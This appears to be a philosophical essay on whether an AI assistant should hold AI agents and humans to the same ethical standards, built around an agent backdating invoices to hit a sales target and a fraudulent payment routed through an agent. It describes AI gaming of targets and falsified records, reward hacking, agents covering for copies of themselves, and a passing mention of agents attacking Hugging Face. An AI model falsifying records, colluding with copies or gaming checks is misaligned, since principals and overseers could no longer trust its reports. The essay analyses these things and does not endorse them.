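# Should an AI apply the same ethical standards to AI agents and humans?

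## What would it mean to judge an AI agent and a human by the same standard?

An AI agent is a software system, usually a large language model with some code around it, that takes actions over several steps. It can run programs, search a company's files or send messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. The textbook divides their uses into two classes, assisting people and interacting with other agents.

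An AI assistant acts for a user or a company, called its principal. In its work it now meets other AI agents, some working for the same principal and some for other people, and it has to decide how to treat them. Humans already have ethical norms for dealing with colleagues, counterparties and strangers. People disagree about whether an assistant should apply those norms unchanged to AI agents, partly because they mean different things by "the same standard".

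In the simplest encounter between AI agents, an assistant with a large task can split it up and hand the parts to sub-agents. Assistants also negotiate. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to the employees for approval.

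Agents also review each other's work. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for mathematical proof in which a team of agents checks each promising answer. The whole system raised one model's success rate on a set of hard problems from 35% to 78%. Other agents share a workspace. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) follows the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue goals for eight hours a day and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. Humans may share the workspace too. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Terry, 2026) studies an AI agent that worked alongside several teams at a large technology company, and reports breakdowns over the unspoken rules of working together and how far to trust the agent.

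Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when one can use another like a tool, sending a request and getting back a result, but struggle as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. A peer is an agent that an assistant meets or works with and that has no authority over the assistant. Peers raise the ethical question most sharply, because the question of whether to report misconduct doesn't arise with a simple tool. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that the question is already a practical one.

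### The altered accounts

Suppose a firm has an assistant that checks its ledger against invoices and bank statements. In early April, the assistant finds that a colleague has changed the dates on several April invoices to March so that first-quarter sales reach their target. The colleague is a human clerk in one version of the case and an AI agent run by the firm in the other. Everything else is the same, including the target the firm set, its instruction to the colleague to keep accurate records, and the edits and times shown in the log.

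The AI version is realistic enough that researchers have built tests for similar behaviour. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents put a performance target ahead of the ethical or safety constraints in their instructions. A language model reads the full record of an agent's actions and rates the agent's misbehaviour from 0 to 5. An agent that edits source files to fix errors, so that the results reflect reality more accurately, gets a 0. An agent that puts the target first in a way that affects whether the results are correct or safe gets at least a 3. The assistant in the example likewise first has to work out whether the colleague corrected the dates or falsified them, whether the colleague is a human or an AI.

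If it looks like falsification, the assistant has three decisions to make:

- **Whether to refuse help.** The colleague may ask it to finish the reconciliation using the new dates.
- **How far to trust the colleague.** More figures will arrive next week, and the assistant can accept them, check a sample or check every line.
- **Whether to report what it found.** An internal report goes to the assistant's own principal or to an overseer whom the principal has designated, such as the finance manager. Whistleblowing means going to an outside party, such as a regulator, without the principal's permission.

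An assistant can make these decisions separately. It might refuse to use the dates and tell nobody, or report the invoices and still trust the colleague's other work. The decisions also need different kinds of evidence. To refuse, the assistant only needs good reason to think that what the colleague wants from it is wrong. To decide whether to trust the colleague, it needs evidence of how the colleague will act in the future. Reporting means making an accusation, which may harm someone else if it is mistaken. So an assistant could reasonably treat the clerk and the agent alike in one decision and differently in another.

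### Same principles, same verdict, same response

Judging an AI agent and a human by the same standard can mean applying the same principles to both. For example, the norm "do not falsify records that other people rely on" would apply to an AI agent as well as a human clerk.

It can also mean reaching the same verdict on the same conduct, so that if the clerk did wrong in moving the invoices, the agent did too, and to the same degree. This requires more than applying the same principle, because a verdict also depends on facts about whoever acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that they are to blame. Similarly, the clerk may have known exactly what the new dates would do to the quarterly figures, while the agent may have misread an ambiguous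 instruction about when to record a sale. The same principle then yields two verdicts without a double standard. Two people could also agree on the verdict and disagree on the principle, if one condemns the agent for dishonesty and the other only for breaking its instructions.

Finally, it can mean that the assistant or the firm responds to an AI agent's conduct and a human's in the same way. Possible responses include refusing to help, checking more carefully, reporting, disciplining, retraining and switching off.

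We can apply the same principles to two agents and still respond to them differently. Parents teach a small child that hitting people is wrong, which is the norm they hold adults to, but they don't call the police when the child hits someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates judging that someone is responsible for an act from holding them responsible, which means responding in the ways that the judgment makes appropriate, often with blame. It also separates excuses, which show that a particular act did not display ill will, from exemptions, which apply to people from whom nobody can reasonably demand better behaviour. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay shaped much of this literature, thought that we take an "objective attitude" to exempt people, regarding them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

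*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that people can require machines to conform to human norms without granting them the moral status or responsibility of humans. Its main reason is that giving a machine a negative score, modifying its values, restricting it or disconnecting it does not have the effect that punishment has on a human.

Others doubt that the responses differ so much. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, considers the objection that penalties work on humans through fear, pain and frustrated desire, which AI agents lack. It replies that agents are goal-oriented, meaning they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. This argument doesn't depend on agents feeling anything when something thwarts their goals.

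Which side is right seems to depend on what a penalty is for. If the aim is to change future conduct, as the philosopher Moritz Schlick held in 1930, then a system that adjusts its behaviour to avoid losing its goals may be a suitable target. If a penalty also expresses blame that the wrongdoer deserves, goal-directed behaviour alone doesn't seem enough to make a system a suitable target. Both sides can keep the norm against falsifying accounts, since they disagree about how to respond when it is broken.

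But an assistant can respond to wrongdoing without punishing anyone, for example by declining to use the altered dates or double-checking next week's figures. So someone who thinks it makes no sense to blame an AI agent could still want the assistant to refuse, check and report exactly as it would with the clerk.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is someone whose conduct others can judge as right or wrong, and a moral patient is someone whom others can wrong. Most adult humans are both, but a baby is a patient and not yet an agent.

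*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011), a paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that first appeared in 2004, defines moral agents as all entities that can in principle be sources of moral action, and moral patients as all entities that can in principle receive it. The paper gives little role to the idea of a pure agent, one that could never be a patient, because such a being would have to resemble Aristotle's God, who affects the world and is never affected by it. AI agents make this idea seem more plausible. A system that can falsify a firm's accounts but has no welfare to damage would come close to being a pure agent in the everyday sense of "agent" and "patient".

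Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar for moral agency in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They define it as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. They distinguish it from moral competence, the capacity to identify what matters morally in a situation and judge it fittingly. By their definition, the agent that moved the invoices may not be a moral agent, but its conduct can still fall short of a norm, and the assistant still has to respond to it. All three decisions arise even under the weaker definition, which requires only conduct that others can judge.

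Whether to judge an AI agent and a human by the same standard is mainly a question about moral agency, because refusing, trusting and reporting are reactions to what a colleague did or may do next. People can decide how to react without knowing whether the colleague can suffer, which may remain unknown for a long time. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

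Moral patiency does matter in some cases. The clerk could lose a job and a reputation over a false report, and would be wronged even if the firm quickly cleared things up. It is much less clear whether a false report can wrong an AI agent. But an agent often acts for people, and an assistant can wrong them by how it treats the agent. Alongside the real market in *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran simulated ones in which no goods changed hands. In some of these, it gave about half the employees a weaker model to bargain for them. The stronger model sold one seller's broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. If those sales had been real, the human seller would have borne the loss, whether or not the weaker model has interests of its own.

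### The two views

The same-standard view holds that an assistant should judge AI agents by the norms it applies to humans. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) come close to stating this view in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They write that when Claude deals with other AI systems, it should "maintain the core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans" in the same roles. Whether someone counts as an operator (a business or developer building on Claude) or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. So a Claude model that directs sub-agents acts as their operator or user, and it treats what they send back as information rather than as instructions. When it bargains with an agent that represents somebody else, it should be courteous as long as the other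 agent maintains basic courtesy, and it may become suspicious if the other agent turns adversarial, much as a sensible human negotiator would with another person.

According to the second half of the passage, Claude should remain "sensitive to relevant differences between humans and AIs", so the same-standard view doesn't require identical treatment. Its defenders can say that an agent with a record of inventing figures deserves less trust, because a clerk with that record would too. They deny that being an AI changes the norm. People who rely on the firm's accounts are equally misinformed whether a human or an AI moved the invoices.

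The different-standard view holds that some norms should change because the agent being judged is an AI. Its supporters point to several differences. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues that trust in machines cannot rest on the assumptions behind trust in people, since a machine's conforming to human values does not show that it can bear the consequences of violating them. Anthropic notes that agents can work for longer than people and take in large bodies of information at once, but are prone to making things up and to reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored. Freire and colleagues worry that treating an AI system as a moral actor can draw attention away from the people who designed and deployed it. In the accounting case, a firm that concludes "the agent cheated" may never ask who gave the agent a sales target and permission to edit invoices.

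A different standard for AI agents could be stricter or more lenient than the one for humans. Someone who favors a different standard might want the assistant to report the agent on weaker evidence than it would need to report the clerk, because an unfounded report does an agent little or no harm. Someone else might want the assistant to report the agent's behavior as a fault rather than as wrongdoing.

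In practice the two views can be hard to tell apart, because the first can count most of the differences that the second appeals to as relevant facts. To tell them apart, we can ask whether a human with the same features would get the same treatment. In the accounting case, many people would think that the assistant should ask the clerk for an explanation before going to the finance manager. Whether it owes the agent the same chance depends on the purpose of asking. If the purpose is to find out what happened, asking the agent may be just as useful, provided its answers are reliable. If the purpose is to be fair to the clerk, whether the same reason applies to the agent depends on whether it can be treated unfairly.

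## Why might consistency require the same standard?

One way to test an assistant for consistency is to ask whether it would treat an AI agent and a human with the same features the same way. Several arguments from moral philosophy, law and the practical problem of fraud assume that an assistant should pass this test. Some of them support much weaker conclusions about AI agents than they first seem to.

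### Treating like cases alike

In *Politics*, Aristotle observes that people agree that "equals ought to have equality", then asks, "equality or inequality of what?" He imagines equally skilled flute players and argues that those from better families shouldn't get better flutes, because they won't play any better. Even if good birth is worth more than skill at the flute, the best flute should still go to the best player. So a difference between people can be important and still be irrelevant to a particular decision.

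The principle behind this is that like cases should be treated alike, which philosophers call formal equality or formal justice. The following argument applies it to the altered accounts.

1. An assistant should judge two cases alike if they are alike in every relevant respect.
2. The clerk who moved the invoices and the AI agent that moved them are alike in every relevant respect.
3. So the assistant should judge the clerk and the agent alike.

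The conclusion follows, and few people would reject the general rule about like cases. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether the clerk and the agent are alike. Aristotle's example suggests checking, for each decision, whether a given difference matters. When the assistant decides whether to finish the reconciliation with the new dates, it matters whether the dates are false, regardless of who typed them. When it decides whether to make a report, it also has to consider how a mistaken accusation would affect the accused, which may well differ between the clerk and the agent. Formal justice is therefore a stronger reason to refuse both than to report both.

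The less familiar half of the principle is to treat unlike cases differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) attributes to Aristotle a distinction between numerical equality, where everyone gets the same amount, and proportional equality, where people get amounts in proportion to how much they have of the relevant quality. Suppose the clerk gets one line in 200 wrong and the agent one in 50. If the assistant checked four times as many of the agent's lines, it would be treating the two equally in the proportional sense, which the same-standard view allows.

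Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong to treat like cases differently. Some think it is irrational, because the judge is being inconsistent without a sufficient reason. Others think it is unjust, because we should be able to justify unequal treatment to the people it affects. On the second view, an AI agent without interests may have no claim to a justification, but the clerk does. If the assistant reports the clerk and overlooks the same edits by the agent, the clerk can fairly ask why, whether or not the agent could complain if it were the only one reported.

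### Hare and universal judgments

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that this kind of consistency, which he called universalizability, was part of the meaning of moral words. Gale, in *Hare's Error*, quotes the central claim from Hare's book *Moral Thinking*: if we judge two situations differently while admitting that they are "identical in their universal descriptive properties, we contradict ourselves". A property is universal if we can describe it without referring to a particular individual, as we can with "being a bookkeeper" but not with "being Maria".

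Suppose the assistant condemns the clerk's edits because they give false figures to people who rely on the accounts. The agent's edits give the same false figures to the same people. So the assistant must either condemn the agent's edits too or name another property that makes the two cases different.

That second option is broad, because "being an AI agent" is itself a universal property that applies to many systems without naming any of them. Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones. "Never kill people" and "never kill people except in self-defence" are equally universal, although the second is more specific. Likewise, "never falsify accounts" and "never falsify accounts unless you are an AI agent" are equally universal, and someone can hold the second without contradicting themselves. Hare accepted in *Freedom and reason* (1963) that nothing substantially moral follows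 from universalizability alone.

Consistency rules out some kinds of favouritism. An assistant might excuse another agent because they both run on the same model. To be consistent, the assistant would have to accept that any agent may excuse others that share its model. That would include an agent at another company that covers up for a copy of itself while the copy cheats the assistant's own principal.

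Hare strengthened the argument from consistency by adding that moral judgments are prescriptive, meaning that anyone who sincerely accepts one is committed to acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives an example from his work. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B can say "I will put A into prison" without inconsistency. But if B says "I ought to put A into prison", B accepts a principle under which C ought to imprison B, and B probably doesn't want that.

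The same test applies to the rule that AI agents may falsify accounts. A bank that lends the firm money because of its first-quarter sales is misled to the same extent whether the clerk or the agent moved the dates, so anyone who imagines being the lender has as much reason to reject an exception for agents as one for clerks. In 1963 Hare allowed that a "fanatic" could escape this kind of argument by caring so much about an ideal that their own interests no longer counted. In this case, a fanatic would have to value automation so much that they would accept being defrauded by an AI agent.

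It's less clear whether there is any point in imagining oneself as the accused agent. Hare thought he could imagine being a stove or a mountain, but saw no point in it, since he couldn't care what happened to him if he were one. If AI agents have no preferences, there is no point in imagining being one of them either. Hare's method would then support condemning the agent's edits for the lender's sake, but not giving the agent the protections we would want if we were the clerk, such as a chance to explain before anyone makes a report.

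Gale doubts that Hare's logic supports even equal concern for everyone affected. Hare believed that universalizability and prescriptivity together lead to utilitarianism, in which everyone's preferences count equally. Gale replies that universalizability only requires us to treat like cases alike, so we could give one party's interests more weight as long as we did so in every relevantly similar case. If Gale is right, somebody could consistently care more about lenders whom humans deceive than about lenders whom AI agents deceive. That view would be odd, but we would need something other than logic to show what is wrong with it.

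### From moral status to conduct

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that what a being is made of doesn't matter morally in itself. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function identically, have identical conscious experiences, and differ only in their substrate, the material that implements them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting this principle to racism, because they think substrate lacks moral significance for the same reason that skin colour does. They allow that substrate can matter indirectly, if it affects whether a being is sentient or what it can do.

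Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle is about moral status, which in their usage means counting morally in one's own right, so it concerns moral patients. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* mainly argues that two entities can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if there is a relevant difference between them, which is also a claim about moral patients. Neither argument is directly about how to judge what an AI agent has done to somebody else, so they are not enough to show that an assistant must hold AI and human colleagues to the same norms.

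The principle also doesn't apply to the clerk and the agent as described, because nobody has shown that they have the same functionality and conscious experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that people widely agreed that the AI systems of their time had no moral status.

Getting from moral status to conduct takes another premise:

1. Substrate alone makes no difference to a being's moral status.
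2. If a feature makes no difference to a being's moral status, it makes no difference to how we should judge the being's conduct.
3. So substrate alone makes no difference to how we should judge a being's conduct.

Having the same moral status doesn't always mean being held to the same standard of conduct. On a common view, a small child has the same moral status as an adult, yet we don't judge the child's conduct as we would the adult's. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs a different argument.

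An earlier passage in the same paper offers a more promising argument. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that when an AI algorithm takes over cognitive work with social dimensions, it "inherits the social requirements". They imagine a bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The bank insists that the algorithm can't be discriminating because it never sees an applicant's race, but the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the algorithm is easy to inspect, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses in poor areas. If it's a complicated neural network, nobody may ever find out why. Rejected applicants have an interest in knowing the reason, whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that algorithms should meet criteria we apply to the humans they replace, including transparency, predictability and incorruptibility.

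One argument for using the same standard is that the duty comes from the job, whoever does it. A bookkeeper has to keep accurate records because other people depend on them. People depend on the records just as much when an AI agent keeps them, so the agent has the same duty. *Claude's Constitution* similarly has Claude treat operators and users according to their roles. This argument doesn't require any view about whether the agent is conscious.

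The argument from roles only covers norms that protect the people who depend on the work. Some workplace norms exist for the worker's own sake, such as giving a clerk a lunch break. If an AI agent does the accounts instead, the people who rely on them don't need the agent to have a break.

### Neutrality in law

In *The Reasonable Robot*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2020) proposes that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour when people and AI perform the same tasks. Abbott argues that unequal rules distort people's choices. For example, the law may forbid a self-driving vehicle even where it is the safest option. A business may automate packing boxes in a warehouse, even though a person would do it better, because AI gets better tax treatment.

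Suppose a person would pack a batch of boxes for $100 and a machine would do it for $110. The employer owes $20 in tax on the person's wages and nothing on the machine. The employer compares $120 with $110 and picks the machine, although the person would have used up $10 less in resources. In general terms, the argument goes like this:

1. If the law favours one kind of performer, people will sometimes choose that kind even when the other would do the task better or more cheaply.
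2. These choices make people worse off overall.
3. So the law should treat the same task in the same way, whoever or whatever performs it.

Neutrality between humans and AI agents is more plausible as a starting point than as a rule without exceptions. A government might accept some inefficiency to protect jobs, or because one of the two causes harms that a comparison of single tasks leaves out.

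Abbott's argument is about law, but a similar one applies to an assistant's norms. Suppose the assistant asks for three supporting documents when a clerk enters a payment and only one when an AI agent does. Managers in a hurry will start entering payments through agents to avoid the extra documents, even in departments where the clerks make fewer mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI agents have moral status or respond to penalties, because the managers choosing between clerks and agents are human.

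We still have to decide what counts as the same task and the same rule. The same limit of 50 payments a day would restrict an agent that can make thousands but not a clerk who makes 20. BRINK's *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*, an interview with Abbott, mentions tax policy, accident law and intellectual property as areas for similar standards. Much of the dispute in those areas is over who pays and who owns what. Whether an AI agent deserves blame is a different kind of question, and an argument about distorted choices doesn't settle it.

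### A fraudulent payment request

Suppose an assistant that handles payments for a firm receives a message from the sales department. The sender says that a supplier has changed banks and asks the assistant to pay a $48,000 invoice to the new account today, skipping the usual phone call to the supplier because the deal is confidential. In fact, the new account belongs to a sales manager who wants to steal the money.

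In one version, the manager writes the message that the assistant receives. In the other, the manager tells an AI agent to get the invoice paid to the new account, and the agent writes an identical message and sends it from the manager's address.

When the assistant can't tell whether a message comes from a human or an agent, it needs a single rule for both. People can paste in text that an agent wrote, agents can write from people's accounts, and either may misdescribe itself. A rough calculation can help decide how strict the rule should be. Suppose that calling the supplier to confirm a payment request costs $5 of someone's time, that one such request in 500 is fraudulent, and that paying a fraudulent one loses $48,000. Paying without a call would then lose an average of $96 per request, so the assistant should arrange the call. Even if agents' requests were ten times less likely to be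 fraudulent, the average loss would be $9.60, which is still more than the cost of the call. Knowing who sent the message would change the decision only if it brought the chance of fraud below about one in 9,600.

This argument applies only where identity is uncertain. A firm can give its agents verified credentials, and in the case of the altered accounts, the log already shows who made the edits. An assistant could also have one rule for verified humans, another for verified agents and a strict rule for everyone else. Uncertainty about identity therefore supports a common standard more for messages from strangers than for dealings with known colleagues.

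Separate standards can also be exploited even when the assistant can always tell humans from agents. Suppose it calls the supplier to check payment requests from humans but pays requests from agents immediately, on the assumption that an agent has no use for stolen money. A manager who wants to steal money learns this and sends the request through an agent. The assistant correctly identifies the sender as an agent, follows its rule for agents and sends the manager the money.

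The argument can be set out as follows:

1. People who want to get away with misconduct will use whichever channel has the weaker checks, if switching is cheap.
2. Switching between sending a request personally and sending it through an agent is often cheap.
3. So a weaker check for one kind of sender will often end up protecting wrongdoers of both kinds.
4. So an assistant should not make its checks weaker for either kind without some way to stop people from switching.

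Firms already follow this reasoning with their human staff. If the finance department exempted requests from directors, fraudsters would pretend to be directors.

Moving a request from a human to an agent is easier than the reverse. The manager can hand a request to an agent in seconds. If the assistant were more lenient towards humans, someone with thousands of fraudulent requests from agents would have to find people to send them or break into people's accounts. The argument is therefore stronger against being more lenient towards agents than against being more lenient towards humans, and it leaves some room for stricter checks on agents that send requests in bulk.

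The consistency argument also supports applying the same checks more strongly than it supports reaching the same verdicts. The manager lied in both versions. The agent may have believed that the supplier had changed banks, in which case it passed on a falsehood without lying. The assistant should hold the payment either way, but it could reasonably conclude that the manager did something wrong and the agent didn't.

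The firm's response afterwards can also create an incentive to use agents. If it records the incident as an agent's error and looks no further, the manager can try again with a different agent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a similar danger in bureaucracies, where officials already avoid blame by following procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody can be held responsible. They suggest that an AI system could protect officials from blame even better. A firm can reduce this danger by tracing the request back to whoever gave the instruction, without punishing the agent as it would punish a person.

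### Is equality an empty idea?

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (*Harvard Law Review*, 1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle of equality, "treat likes alike," has no content until we add some other value that determines which people and treatments are alike. Once we have added that value, he argued, we no longer need the principle.

Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, reconstructs the argument that comparing people adds nothing to the principle that people who are alike should be treated alike. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, because no two people are identical. If it meant alike in some respect, everybody would have to get the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in a respect that matters morally, and we need a moral rule to pick out that respect. But once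 we have the rule, we can apply it to each person directly, without comparing them.

If the norm against falsifying records covers AI agents, the agent in the accounting case broke it, and we can see this without comparing the agent to the clerk. If the norm covers only humans, pointing out that the clerk did the same thing won't extend it to the agent.

This objection is serious for formal justice and universalizability, since neither determines which features are relevant. It also has some force against Abbott's neutrality, because someone has to decide when two tasks are the same. It has less force against the substrate principle, which specifies a feature that is irrelevant to moral status. It hardly affects the argument about routing fraud through agents, which depends on what a thief would do and not on any claim that humans and agents are equals.

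Burton replies that rules are empty in the same sense as equality. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech". Suppose a state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy. To decide whether the amendment protects hanging the effigy, a court has to judge whether the act is more like criticising the governor in a speech or hanging an actual person. The words of the rule don't settle which similarity counts. So if we gave up equality for being empty, we would have to give up rules as well, and Burton thinks we should keep both.

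This seems right about the altered accounts. But if the agent misread its instructions, it is unclear whether it "falsified" anything. We can work this out by asking whether we would call the same mistake by a clerk falsification. The comparison helps us understand what the rule covers, even though the rule came first.

*In Defense of Equality* (Chemerinsky, 1983) instead argues that Westen shows only that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky thinks we need the concept because no other concept tells us that it matters when people are treated differently. *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (Westen, 1983) answers that the emptiness is part of what equality means, illustrating this with the Declaration of Independence's "all men are created equal."

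Even if Westen is right about the concept, consistency may still affect who has to give reasons. Hare held that if we want to treat two people differently, "some difference must be cited". Political philosophers have a related idea, the presumption of equality, under which anyone who favours an unequal distribution must justify it. But that presumption applies to how a political community shares goods among its members, and Westen has criticised it even there. It's hard to see why it should extend to AI agents. Someone could just as well argue that humans and AI agents are so different that anyone who wants to treat them alike must justify doing so.

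The assistant's own earlier judgment is a better basis for the burden. If the assistant condemned the clerk because the new dates mislead people who rely on the accounts, it has already accepted a reason that applies to the agent, and it can't drop that reason without explaining why. It could argue that people cannot hold an AI agent to account as they can a person, or that an agent has different capabilities and can exist in many copies. Anyone who makes either argument has to show that the difference is relevant to the decision at hand, unlike birth, which is irrelevant to who should get the best flute.

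The weight of this burden depends on the original reason. Suppose the assistant had condemned the clerk for breaking a promise to follow a professional code. The agent never made such a promise, so the assistant could easily explain why it doesn't accuse the agent of breaking one. The assistant would still need a separate explanation for ignoring the false dates.

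## Does it matter that an AI agent cannot be held to account as a person can?

Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct. If a clerk moves the dates on invoices, for example, the firm can ask for an explanation and, if it is poor, discipline the clerk, dismiss them or sue them for the losses. The firm can also ask an AI agent why it moved the dates, but it can't dock the agent's pay, and dismissing the agent just means closing a program.

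One argument for a different standard is that norms of conduct bind only those who can answer for breaking them. On this view, an assistant shouldn't judge an AI agent by the norms for people, because the agent can't answer as a person can. Whether that is right depends partly on what accountability does among humans and how much of it still works on an AI agent.

### What accountability does

Among humans, accountability deters misconduct, repairs harm, expresses blame and gives others a reason to trust.

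Deterrence depends on what someone expects to lose. Suppose moving the dates would earn the clerk a $2,000 bonus, and the clerk expects a one in ten chance of losing a job worth $60,000 as a result. The expected loss is $6,000, so even a clerk who cares only about money has a reason to leave the dates alone. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose. If the firm starts a new copy for each task and shuts it down afterwards, the copy that moved the dates will be gone before anyone checks them. A threat might still work on an agent whose training has made it avoid whatever the firm threatens, but the firm would have to test whether it does.

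On the other hand, a developer can change an agent much more directly than anyone can change a clerk. Disciplining one clerk affects the others only by example, while retraining a model changes every copy that runs the new version. When retraining works, it may prevent a repeat better than any penalty would. But someone has to notice the problem first, whereas a penalty can discourage misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

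An agent can repair some of the damage. It can restore the original dates from the log, recalculate the quarterly figures and write to everyone who received the wrong ones. But it owns nothing, so it can't compensate anybody. If a bank lent money because of the false figures and lost $30,000, somebody else has to pay. The difference between the agent and the clerk is smaller than it seems, because the clerk may not have $30,000 either, and people whom an employee has harmed usually seek compensation from the employer.

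Blame has to be directed at someone. The firm can blame the clerk months later, because the clerk is still the same person and probably remembers the invoices. It isn't obvious whether blaming the agent would mean blaming the copy that made the edits, the model that many other firms also use, or the combination of model, instructions and stored notes that the firm calls its bookkeeping agent. By the time the finance manager objects, the copy may have ended and the firm may have switched to another model. A new copy can read the log and suggest why the earlier one changed the dates, but a new clerk could do the same for a predecessor's edits.

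Accountability also supports trust, since people rely on the clerk partly because the clerk has something to lose. Even if an AI agent has nothing to lose, its developer can. If the developer has to pay for the agent's mistakes, it has a reason to test the agent, and that gives the firm some reason to rely on it.

### Resentment and management

Of these four functions, philosophers most often doubt that blame can be appropriate for a machine. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, points out that if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if they do it out of contempt, but I would normally resent only the contemptuous act. On this account, blame responds to the ill will or indifference that an act shows towards other people. Blaming the agent for the invoices therefore makes sense only if it has something like good or ill will that its edits can show.

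The alternative is the objective attitude, in which we manage someone instead of resenting them. Strawson thought that when we take a wholly objective attitude to someone, we can talk or negotiate with them but can't really reason with them. AI agents built on language models don't fit this description well. A manager can tell the agent that the new dates will mislead the bank, and the agent may put the old ones back, apparently for that reason. The manager can also rewrite the agent's instructions or replace it overnight, which nobody could do to a colleague.

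Strawson allowed that we can both manage people and hold them responsible. Parents move between managing small children and treating them as people who can be at fault, and we sometimes take the objective attitude to ordinary adults, for instance when we are tired of arguing with them. So the fact that firms manage their AI agents doesn't show that the agents can't be responsible for anything.

In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy argues that current language models already meet most of the conditions for moral responsibility. A responsible agent has to be able to consider reasons and act on them, and a good argument can change a model's conclusion. A responsible agent may also need free will, in a sense compatible with its actions having causes. Genes, environment and chance determine what humans do, timfduffy argues, while a model's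 output depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the text in front of it and chance, so neither seems much freer than the other. If the purpose of holding an agent responsible is to improve its choices, telling models that others expect them to act morally may well achieve that.

Some philosophers think that blame must be deserved and that only a conscious being can deserve it. timfduffy has "no clue" whether models are conscious, but gives less weight to views that base blame on what someone deserves than to views that base it on its effects.

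One reply is that persuading a model is not the same as giving it a reason, because a bad argument or an irrelevant change of wording may also persuade it. Developers could test the agent for this in a way that nobody can test the clerk. They could restore it to its state just before the edits and run it 100 times, warning it in half the runs that a bank will rely on the figures. If it moves the dates in 40 of the 50 runs without the warning and in 2 of the 50 with it, it appears to be responding to a reason. But if the developers rephrase the warning and the agent moves the dates in 30 runs out of 50, it was mostly responding to the phrasing.

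Another reply is that moral responsibility needs feeling as well as reasoning, because someone who has never felt pain can't fully understand what is wrong with causing it. This is more convincing for cruelty than for bookkeeping. To see what is wrong with the new dates, the agent needs to understand that the bank will lend money on false information, and it is hard to see why that would require having suffered a loss itself. A reader of the post objects that people hold each other responsible partly by convention, and that philosophers looked for reasons to justify this afterwards. If some of those reasons are bad, meeting them proves little about models or people.

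Freire and colleagues use a more cautious term, "agentic tool", for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy while humans still set its objectives, limits and conditions of use. The term implies that the system acts, but not that it has humanlike intentions or moral responsibility.

People disagree less about this in practice than one might expect. timfduffy thinks that models may deserve praise or blame but opposes using this to justify rewarding or punishing them, arguing that incentives work only while humans keep control and that it is better to build models that want to be good. timfduffy also leans towards holding the particular copy responsible, since copies share little or no memory, and would leave legal accountability with the developer, the company that runs the model or the user, who are the only parties left to hold to account if the copy has already ended.

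### The responsibility gap

It may also be unfair to blame the humans. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For ordinary products, this divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no one expects candles to do that.

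Machines that learn upset this division of responsibility. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses a meeting and loses a lot of money as a result. The building's managers didn't tell the elevator to do this. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own program since leaving the factory, and that nobody could have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of machine actions.

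Much of Matthias's argument applies to language models, because developers can't predict from the weights what a model will do with a particular firm's invoices, and its behaviour also depends on instructions and documents that the developer never sees. The elevator isn't an exact parallel, though, since language models usually don't change their weights while they work.

The argument seems to require more foresight than responsibility does. Matthias considers the reply that the manufacturer can predict the elevator's performance statistically, and answers that statistics are no guarantee against a particular error. But we often hold people responsible for risks without requiring them to predict the particular harm. If the firm knows that its agent gets one line in 50 wrong, and the firm still sends a 1,000-line ledger to the bank unchecked, it should expect about 20 errors. Not knowing which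 20 lines would be wrong is hardly an excuse. Matthias comes close to conceding this, allowing in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

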